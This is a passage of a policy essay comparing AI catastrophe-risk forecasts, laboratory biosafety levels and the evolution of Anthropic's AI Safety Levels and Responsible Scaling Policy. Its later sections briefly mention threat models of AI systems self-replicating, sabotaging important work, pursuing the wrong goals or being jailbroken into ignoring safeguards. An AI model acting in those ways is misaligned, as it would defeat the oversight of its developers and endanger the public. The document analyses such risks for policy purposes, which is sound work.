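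Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* describes an experiment in which the institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had tested it on them. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, conceded in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

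Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), at MIT and the University of Queensland, tried to be more specific in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. From September to November 2025, they surveyed 272 people who work on AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Participants rated whichever of the 24 risks they knew about. The question, as published by MIT FutureTech, was "Assuming Business as Usual, how likely is each of the following levels of harm", followed by the name of the risk and "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". Participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

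On average, participants gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Eighteen of the 24 risks received estimates of 10 percent or more. When they assumed that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five remained above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

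These figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's 0.35 percent by 2030, because the tournament and the Delphi study defined "catastrophic" differently. The tournament counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi study counted any event that caused $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of truth and trust. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", although a purely financial disaster would also have qualified.

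There are other reasons to be cautious about the Delphi figures. They are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, as probably happened in the 2023 survey, where the mean was three times the median. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks. The participants were not trained forecasters, and some had volunteered, perhaps because they were especially worried. Adding up the 24 figures would not give an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also point out that many risk frameworks would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, but those frameworks rely on better estimates than these.

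The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, notes that this may help researchers distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In a round held between May 19 and June 10, 2026, and reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 1, 5 and 10 percent if progress is rapid.

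Much of the risk in these answers therefore depends on how fast AI advances. A single probability of catastrophe combines a guess about speed with a guess about danger, so listeners can't tell which guess they disagree with.

### The case for stating a number anyway

Defenders of explicit probabilities point out that everyone involved already makes claims about likelihood. An official who calls a danger "negligible" may mean 1 percent or one in a million, and listeners will interpret the word differently. If one adviser says 10 percent and another says one in a million, they at least know that they disagree. They can also say in advance how much they would change their estimates if, for example, an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a national power grid.

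Numerical forecasts also create a record that others can check. On December 15, 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by January 28, 2022, and 70 percent by February 11, while some commentators were still flatly predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. The users' estimates were more useful than those flat predictions, even though the users, too, lacked a clear reference class for the event they were forecasting.

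However, Metaculus users learned the answer within ten weeks. Most forecasters who give an extinction estimate for 2100 will be dead before anyone can check their accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. An explicit number makes an extinction forecaster easier to understand but does much less to make them accountable.

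Another defense is that an official who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguard pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2 percent. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower, but the public cannot examine that assumption because it is never stated.

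A version of this reply can be made against Narayanan and Kapoor. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and say that such policies would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about likelihood. A reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of this if the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a 15 percent estimate is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a cutoff of around 0.015 percent.

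Still, rejecting the safeguard implies only that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2 percent, not what the chance is. The official may also have rejected it for a reason unrelated to likelihood, such as doubts about the government's legal authority. And the calculation requires knowing how much the safeguard would reduce the danger, which can't be worked out from the probability of catastrophe alone. Another of the essay's readers makes this point by comparing AI with asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, but AI has no comparable baseline because companies try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons.

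Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Where such policies exist, officials can act without settling the dispute. The tournament offers some support for this. When Hadshar and the institute's researchers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though their probabilities of AI catastrophe were very different.

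If the only effective safeguard is expensive and would be worth the money only if the risk is high, officials have to take a position on how high the risk is. Placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions then has the same practical effect as assuming that the risk is low. That may be the right rule for a liberal democracy, but the people who would be killed in a catastrophe also have a claim to the government's protection.

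### Forecasts that someone can score

Most of these objections apply to extinction estimates and much less to forecasts of smaller, nearer events. In the June 2026 round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. The two groups had disagreed far more about extinction in 2022.

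Some questions will have answers much sooner. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can compare those forecasts with the FBI's next figures. For some kinds of misuse, researchers can also model expected harm by separately estimating the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

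Even these questions need careful definitions. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that the suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models.

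Narayanan and Kapoor accept the use of AI milestone forecasts in policymaking, but they warn that a question precise enough to score may no longer capture what officials want to know. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the site defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

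Critics also doubt that combining many people's forecasts makes them more accurate, since the forecasters may share the same biases. On the tournament's short-run questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. An official could reasonably use such a forecast to plan next year's cybersecurity spending, but success on short-run questions would not show which of the same forecasters' extinction estimates to believe.

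## How do biosafety levels work, and what do they classify?

Laboratories have managed dangerous microbes for half a century without agreed probabilities of an accident. They rely on biosafety levels (BSLs), on which Anthropic loosely modeled its AI levels. A biosafety level classifies the precautions for a piece of work rather than the microbe itself, though people often speak of a "level 4 virus". The same virus can require different levels for different tasks.

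### From hazard classes to a national manual

Scientists have published reports of laboratory infections since about 1900. The researchers Pike and Sulkin found 4,079 laboratory infections between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal, according to the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*, which reproduces the introduction to the US government's biosafety manual. In more than 80 percent of the cases, nobody could identify the accident that caused the infection. The reports also seldom contained enough data to work out how often workers fell ill. One exception was a 1974 survey of Danish clinical chemistry laboratories, which found that staff caught hepatitis at a rate of 2.3 cases per 1,000 employees a year, seven times the rate in the general population.

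Even without such rates, specialists could rank microbes by how they spread and how sick they made people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did this in a booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, which laboratories used from 1969. It sorted human pathogens into four classes. By the 1974 edition, it also included a fifth class for foreign animal diseases and the principle that containment should be stricter for more hazardous microbes.

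Two other sets of rules dealt with dangers that were still hypothetical. In 1974 the National Cancer Institute set three levels of containment for work with viruses that cause cancer in animals, in case they could also cause it in people. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA outside a living cell. They described four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and explained how to assign each experiment to a level. These rules are a closer precedent for AI than the disease classes are, because their writers had no record of past harm to use.

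The CDC and NIH combined this work in 1984 in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). According to the National Research Council's *Biosafety in the Laboratory* (1989), which reprints the 1984 text, biosafety levels 1 to 4 parallel P1 to P4 and fit the criteria for the four disease classes. The sixth edition of BMBL came out in 2020.

### The four levels

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The typical agents in the table come from the 1984 manual. Most of the requirements come from the sixth edition, as condensed by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021).

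| Level | Typical agent | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium not known to sicken healthy adults | Hand-washing, no food or drink, daily cleaning of work surfaces | Gloves and lab coats; no special containment | Ordinary room with a sink and easily cleaned surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Hepatitis B virus | Limited access, health program for staff | Safety cabinet for any step that may splash or create a fine spray | Conventional laboratory |
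| BSL-3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis | Controlled access, sealed double containers for live material leaving the room | Safety cabinet for all work with live agents; respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row; ventilation that draws air inward |
| BSL-4 | Lassa fever virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of life-support systems | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or gas-tight cabinets | Airlocks, sealed walls, floors and ceilings, and a dedicated air system |

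A biological safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure, usually open at the front, that keeps airborne microbes away from the worker's face. Cabinets and buildings matter more at the higher levels because of how the microbes infect people. Level 2 microbes typically infect people through needle accidents, swallowing or splashes, so careful work at an open bench can be safe. Level 3 microbes can infect people through the air, including people who aren't doing the experiment. Level 4 is for microbes that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment.

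Level 4 also covers some microbes that scientists don't yet understand. According to a summary chart from North Dakota State University, agents that closely resemble a known level 4 agent stay at level 4 until there are enough data to reassign them.

### How risk groups relate to levels

Biologists classify the microbes themselves by risk group. The NIH version has four:

- Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults.
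- Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable.
- Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment may be available, and they threaten the infected person more than the community.
- Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease, usually without available treatment, and threaten both.

Despite its name, a risk group mainly describes hazard, and some countries call it a hazard group. It doesn't include the chance that a laboratory worker will be exposed. It depends partly on whether medicine can prevent or cure the disease, so a microbe's risk group isn't fixed.

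Risk groups and biosafety levels both run from 1 to 4, but a group 3 microbe does not always belong in a level 3 laboratory. BMBL's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from the manual's fifth edition, warns that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels. To choose a level, an assessor starts with the microbe, including how few particles can cause an infection and how long it survives outside a host, then considers the planned procedure, the equipment and the skill of the staff.

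The danger of working with an organism can depend heavily on the procedure, even though its risk group stays the same. *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, can infect someone who inhales about ten particles, so any step that puts it into the air is dangerous. One such step is using a sonic homogenizer, which breaks up material with sound waves. In experiments, running the device with as much air as possible mixed into the liquid produced about 200 times as much airborne material as running it with as little as possible.

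A biosafety committee or specialist at the institution assigns a level to each project, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency. They sometimes have to do this before anyone knows what the microbe is, as when hospital laboratories receive blood and sputum from undiagnosed patients. The 1984 manual recommended level 2 for the first handling of such samples, except in extraordinary cases such as a suspected hemorrhagic fever.

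Assessors can also be too cautious. Unnecessary safeguards cost money, and the BMBL chapter warns that workers may bypass safeguards that are too burdensome. But it also advises laboratories to consider extra safeguards when they have too little information to judge the risk.

### One virus at several levels

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows how this works. CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2021) set different requirements for different tasks:

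| Task | Containment |
|---|---|
| Routine diagnosis, including analysis of genetic material extracted from a sample | BSL-2 |
| Concentrating virus from sewage to monitor an outbreak | BSL-2 room with one-way airflow, plus BSL-3 precautions such as respirators |
| Growing the virus in cell culture | BSL-3 |
| Infecting animals with the virus | Animal BSL-3, with respirators |

A standard diagnostic test extracts and copies the virus's genetic material, so it doesn't require any live virus to multiply. Culturing the virus produces more of it, so a spill or spray would expose people to a larger dose. The risk of working with sewage falls between the two because the work concentrates scattered virus into a small volume without growing it. At the lower end of risk, people used rapid tests outside laboratories, as WHO (2021) noted when it announced its new biosafety manual.

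The CDC's guidance for laboratory work with sewage also shows that four levels were too few. Level 2 seemed too weak and level 3 stricter than necessary, so the agency combined a level 2 room with level 3 precautions. It also told every laboratory to assess its own site and activities, even for tasks that fit a level, because factors such as a high volume of tests might call for more protection.

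### What an inspector can check

Inspectors can verify much of a high-level laboratory with instruments. Air should flow from the corridor into a level 3 room so that airborne microbes don't drift out, even if a fan breaks. The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL3 ABSL3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023) lists the failures to consider: a broken exhaust fan, a power cut that stops the supply and exhaust fans together, and the return of power afterward. The program, which regulates American work with certain dangerous microbes and toxins, counts reversed airflow and dead alarms as major problems. Its *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* also includes yes-or-no questions about whether the laboratory has tested its alarms and certified its air filters within the past year.

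Safety cabinets undergo similar tests. According to Michigan State University, technicians certify them by checking the filters for leaks, measuring airspeed and watching how smoke moves through the cabinet. Cabinets used with human pathogens need certification every year.

These checks rely on measurements and a second inspector can repeat them, so they meet two of the anchor tests drawn from asteroid ratings. But they show only that a laboratory meets the requirements of level 3. The people who assessed the experiment had to judge whether level 3 was the right choice for it.

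Training is harder to verify than airflow. An inspector can confirm that a worker has completed a course, but not that the worker will be careful when busy. In one hospital laboratory, a staff member accidentally transferred a culture of *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that spreads through the air, on an open bench, outside the protection of a safety cabinet. Eight of the laboratory's 26 members became infected.

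The available infection records can't show whether laboratories are choosing the right levels or how much safety each level adds. A literature search by Harding and Byers, covering roughly the 20 years after Pike and Sulkin's work, found 1,267 infections with symptoms and 22 deaths, far fewer than in the earlier surveys. Better equipment and training may explain the drop, but nobody knows how many infections went unreported or how many people were at risk. Passing an inspection also doesn't show how likely a microbe is to escape, the central question in a dispute over a US animal-disease laboratory.

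### Where the levels are binding

The US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes itself in its foreword as "an advisory document" and acknowledges that some people may use it as a regulation even though it isn't one. It adds that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions, so laboratories should start by assessing the particular experiment.

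Other rules make the levels a legal requirement or a condition of funding. Any institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH guidelines, which have their own containment levels. The guidelines apply to all such research there, including projects with other funders. Institutions that take no NIH money for this work don't have to follow them, but many do.

Federal regulations also cover select agents, the listed microbes and toxins that the Federal Select Agent Program oversees. They set a general requirement that a laboratory's procedures "must be sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". The program's checklists for levels 3 and 4 cite the manual's sixth edition alongside the regulations, so the advisory manual helps inspectors decide whether a laboratory has met a binding requirement. Specialists can therefore revise technical details without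 waiting for a legislature, but it is also hard to tell advice from law.

Some countries have written risk groups into law. In those countries, new evidence about a microbe may not change what laboratories must do until someone amends the list.

### Why WHO stopped starting with levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first biosafety manual in 1983, and many countries based their national codes on it. The earlier editions described risk groups and biosafety levels, but WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) no longer uses them as the starting point. Its foreword says that although they may have been a logical place to begin, they led people to believe that a microbe's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level.

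Kojima, Makison Booth and other specialists revising the manual had argued for this change in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, published in *Science* in April 2018. They complained that laboratories automatically matched the numbers, using level 3 for group 3 microbes, and often skipped the assessment. Risk groups were supposed to reflect conditions in a particular country, such as whether a disease was already common there, but many people applied one country's list everywhere, even though countries classified some microbes differently.

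Matching the numbers also ignored what laboratories were doing with the microbe. They typically handled Ebola virus only under high containment, whatever the procedure, and Kojima and colleagues suspected that this had led countries to build expensive facilities they didn't need. The problem got worse after the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies genetic material and was invented in the year of WHO's first manual, let laboratories diagnose many diseases without growing the microbe. Rules based on the microbe alone still required the same containment for this safer method.

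Cost was another objection. A level 3 laboratory needs complex ventilation, engineers who can repair it and money for annual running costs. Poorer countries often built such laboratories with help from donors and then struggled to maintain them. Kojima and colleagues warned that these laboratories could take money from ordinary ones and leave those more vulnerable to accidents. They wrote that there was no evidence that complex containment made workers safer during routine diagnosis or research with small amounts of infectious material.

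They also argued that the higher levels put too much emphasis on engineering and too little on people. A review of recent laboratory infections had found that most resulted from human factors, such as poor training or misuse of protective equipment, rather than equipment failures. This is a good reason to spend more on training, but it doesn't show that the engineering is unnecessary. Infections from equipment failures may be rare because laboratories maintain their equipment. All seven of the article's authors coordinated or contributed to the new manual, so they were arguing for their own reforms.

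### Likelihood and consequence

Under WHO's replacement, a vial of Ebola-infected blood is a hazard that poses a risk only if someone is exposed to it. The assessor therefore estimates how likely the planned work is to expose someone or release the microbe, and how bad the result would be. A procedure that produces a spray makes exposure more likely. A microbe that can infect people in tiny doses makes the consequences worse, but doesn't make an accident more likely. A large volume or high concentration makes exposure or release more likely and the consequences worse.

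The assessor then combines the two judgments in a matrix. Likelihood can be "unlikely", "possible" or "likely", and consequences can be "negligible", "moderate" or "severe". If exposure during a planned experiment is likely and the consequences would be severe, the initial risk rating is very high. If a cabinet and better training make exposure unlikely, the rating falls to medium. The laboratory must then accept the remaining risk, add more precautions or abandon the experiment.

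Most laboratory work needs only what WHO calls core requirements, a basic set of good practices, training and equipment. Riskier work needs heightened control measures, which the laboratory chooses to suit the danger. For example, a laboratory whose work produces infectious sprays needs equipment to capture them, but may not need a new building. Very little work requires maximum containment, such as experiments with pathogens whose diseases have been eradicated worldwide.

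These three categories resemble the old levels, and the top one is very similar to BSL-4. They differ mainly in the middle category, where a laboratory assembles its own set of precautions instead of adopting a standard one. Kojima and colleagues intended the new system to be more continuous than the old levels.

WHO's method also has weaknesses. It uses a risk matrix, the tool whose faults Cox described, and the version in the manual gives no frequencies for "unlikely" or "likely". WHO presents the matrix as a simplified example and tells institutions to recognize the limits of whatever method they choose. It also lets each organization decide what risk is acceptable where national law doesn't, and expects the results to vary considerably between laboratories and countries. This makes a WHO-style assessment harder for an outside official to check, because the official has to review the reasoning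 behind it rather than compare the laboratory with a published list, as with level 3.

Still, the likelihood WHO asks for is much easier to estimate than the probability of an AI catastrophe, because it concerns one procedure in one laboratory. The assessor can watch the procedure, inspect the room and ask how often the power fails.

### What national practice has kept

National authorities and universities still use the levels. The US manual's sixth edition, published in the same year as WHO's fourth, includes all four levels, although it also has a more detailed, six-step risk assessment. The University of California's standard for validating and running its BSL-3 laboratories cites guidance from as recently as 2024. Guidance from the University of Auckland (2024) uses both risk groups and biosafety levels, and distinguishes between them.

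WHO did not tell countries to abolish risk groups or biosafety levels. Its manual advises laboratories to comply with national regulations first and then choose further precautions. Kojima and colleagues asked governments that had put risk groups into law to update them regularly, and suggested that guidelines or standards would usually be more flexible than legislation for setting specific precautions. Levels also remain useful because architects have to design a laboratory's walls and ventilation before anyone knows every experiment it will house.

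The levels were designed mainly to prevent accidents, so a laboratory can meet every BSL-4 requirement and still publish a method that would help someone make a weapon. Protection against theft and deliberate misuse belongs to a separate field, biosecurity, where governments have done less. Global BioLabs (2023), a survey of high-containment laboratories, found that 27 countries had BSL-4 laboratories but only one had comprehensive national legislation on dual-use research, which is research that could also be used to cause harm.

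## How did biosafety levels become AI Safety Levels?

Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels in September 2023, when it introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that it has since revised eight times. It wanted to stop criminals from using its models to make weapons and thieves from stealing the models, as well as to prevent accidents. The levels were central to the first version of the policy, but by 2026 they were little more than a name for safeguards already in use.

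### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) aimed to prevent catastrophes. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It distinguished the danger of letting people use a model from the danger of possessing one, which exists because someone might steal it. Each level therefore had one set of measures for guarding the model's weights and another for releasing the model. Each level also included the measures of the levels below it.

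| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapons information that is too unreliable to be useful | Keeps out opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, detection of misuse |
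| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Makes theft unlikely for groups other than states, and expensive for states | Stronger misuse controls; expert testers attack the model and find no risk of catastrophe |
| ASL-4 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought that other companies' leading models probably belonged there too.

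Either of two abilities would move a model to ASL-3. The first was helping people cause a catastrophe significantly more than search engines and textbooks already did. Anthropic gave no number for this and acknowledged that experts disagreed about how such attacks would happen. The second was an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 percent overall success rate on a list of tasks. Testers also had to count abilities that a model could gain through extra work costing less than 1 percent of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, they had to consider what someone could achieve with almost $1 million of further training, better prompts and added tools.

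A model's level could also fall, as a microbe's risk group can. If governments improved their defenses against biological attacks, a model that had needed ASL-3 safeguards might need only ASL-2. But Anthropic ruled out lowering a level on the grounds that competitors had released equally dangerous models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company uses the others' products to excuse its own.

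The policy committed Anthropic to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the requirements of the relevant level. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any definition written in 2023 to be out of date soon. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and the tests for each later level before training any model at the level below.

### How similar are the two schemes?

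The table compares biosafety practice in the United States with Anthropic's policy.

| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the level? | A committee or specialist at the institution | Anthropic |
| What has a level? | The precautions for a piece of work | At first both models and safeguards, since October 2024 only safeguards |
| Does the hazard stay the same? | Mostly, though treatments and new evidence can change a microbe's risk group | No, because people find new ways to use a finished model |
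| Did the precautions exist beforehand? | Yes | Mostly for ASL-2, only partly for ASL-3, not for ASL-4 |
| Do outsiders inspect? | Federal inspectors check work with listed agents | Outside reviewers, whom Anthropic selects, examine its reports in some circumstances |

Both schemes let the institution that does the work choose its own level. But a biosafety committee that chooses a high level only makes one experiment more expensive, while a high enough AI Safety Level could have stopped Anthropic from selling its main product.

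Users keep finding better prompts for a finished model and connecting it to new tools, so a test result can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required the company to consider retesting a model after six months of such improvements.

Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs are for systems that nobody has built. The 1976 rules for recombinant DNA also dealt with hypothetical dangers. Engineers can check a laboratory's airflow before any microbe arrives, but nobody can fully test a model's safeguards against attack until the model, or one very like it, exists. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that developers generally could not yet produce positive evidence that a model was safe.

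The biggest difference is that laboratories don't distribute their cultures to the public. Anthropic's rules for protecting model weights resemble laboratory containment, but its rules for releasing a model have no real equivalent in biosafety. Those rules have to work while huge numbers of strangers use the model, including some who are trying to defeat the rules.

### From fixed tests to arguments

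The first major revision of the policy took effect in October 2024. "ASL" now referred only to groups of safeguards, and Anthropic introduced the term "capability threshold" for the abilities that made them necessary. A footnote in the 2023 policy had already described safeguards as the primary meaning of "ASL", but it allowed people to call a model "ASL-3" as shorthand. The new terms separated the hazard from the precautions, as "risk group" and "biosafety level" do in biology.

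Anthropic also stopped committing to particular tests. Its staff now had to argue, from all the available evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. The best tests also changed too often for the company's board to approve each one.

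These were real problems, but the change made it harder for outsiders to check a company's conclusion. An outsider with access to the model could in principle repeat a list of tasks and see whether the model passed half of them, whereas an argument that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold has to be judged on its reasoning. The World Health Organization accepted a similar drawback when it asked laboratories to assess each procedure instead of starting with biosafety levels.

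Experience with the first policy also influenced the revision. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval to six months. It also dropped the fixed margin because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise figure.

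The company also stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. They now prompted further testing instead. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it studied the threat, and had since decided that such limited abilities did not require ASL-3. That may well be right, but anyone comparing Anthropic's decisions from 2023 and 2025 has to check which rule applied. By contrast, when astronomers reworded the Torino scale in 2005, they left the calculations alone, so a rating still meant the same thing.

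By March 2025, a single number could no longer describe a model. Version 2.1 had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research:

- CBRN-3 meant significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. It required ASL-3 safeguards for both security and release.
- CBRN-4 meant substantially helping a moderately well-funded state weapons program. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified.
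- AI R&D-4 meant fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It required ASL-3 security and an argument that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals.
- AI R&D-5 meant dramatically accelerating AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security.

A model at threshold 4 for research therefore needed security at level 3. Readers could easily misinterpret these numbers, much as laboratories had assumed that a group 3 microbe always needed a level 3 room. Cyberattacks had no threshold, only a promise of continued assessment.

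In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. It wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. This weakened the original idea of a ladder of levels, because a model can be very good at programming without being equally helpful to someone making a weapon.

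If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low, which is different from finding the model dangerous. That month it also narrowed the security standard. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had required protection from thieves who were not working for a state, and the only insiders it exempted were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same structure, but a revised footnote removed the requirement to protect against any sophisticated insider or any insider working for a state.

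Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It said they were more likely to get one by jailbreaking a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, than through theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic changed the requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, keeps capability thresholds but no longer specifies which controls future models would need. "ASL-3" remains the name of the protections Anthropic already uses. For more capable models, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining danger.

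It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes both as of version 3.4.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | The model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
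| Replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise governments on early detection | The same is true of well-funded groups |
| Sabotaging important work, in the case of AI systems with extensive access | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
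| Automating or dramatically accelerating the research of large, expert teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish the findings | Neither state-backed users, malicious employees nor the AI systems themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The hazard scale has become more like a written risk assessment. The right-hand column is mostly about likelihood, although it contains no probabilities. A developer has to argue how much a model changes the chance of a disaster, not just list the model's abilities. Anthropic also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover the danger that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

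Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", because it did not yet know which controls would work. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. The company had hoped crossing one would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its public case. It also thought American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, leaving little interest in federal safety rules.

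Another reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which has a five-step scale for protecting model weights. RAND wrote that the top step, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

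The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and a careful developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. This may be true, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, the result is the race to the bottom that Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to prevent.

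Version 3 partly reverses that footnote. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. If it does so when the overall danger is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to raise public awareness. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

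### Pressure on the people who decide

Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of if-then commitments in 2024. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He has said the old policy distorted the company's judgment about its own models.

ASL-3 had given staff a demanding goal that they could reach. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many parts of the company to work together on blocking jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But most people took ASL-4 to require protection from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

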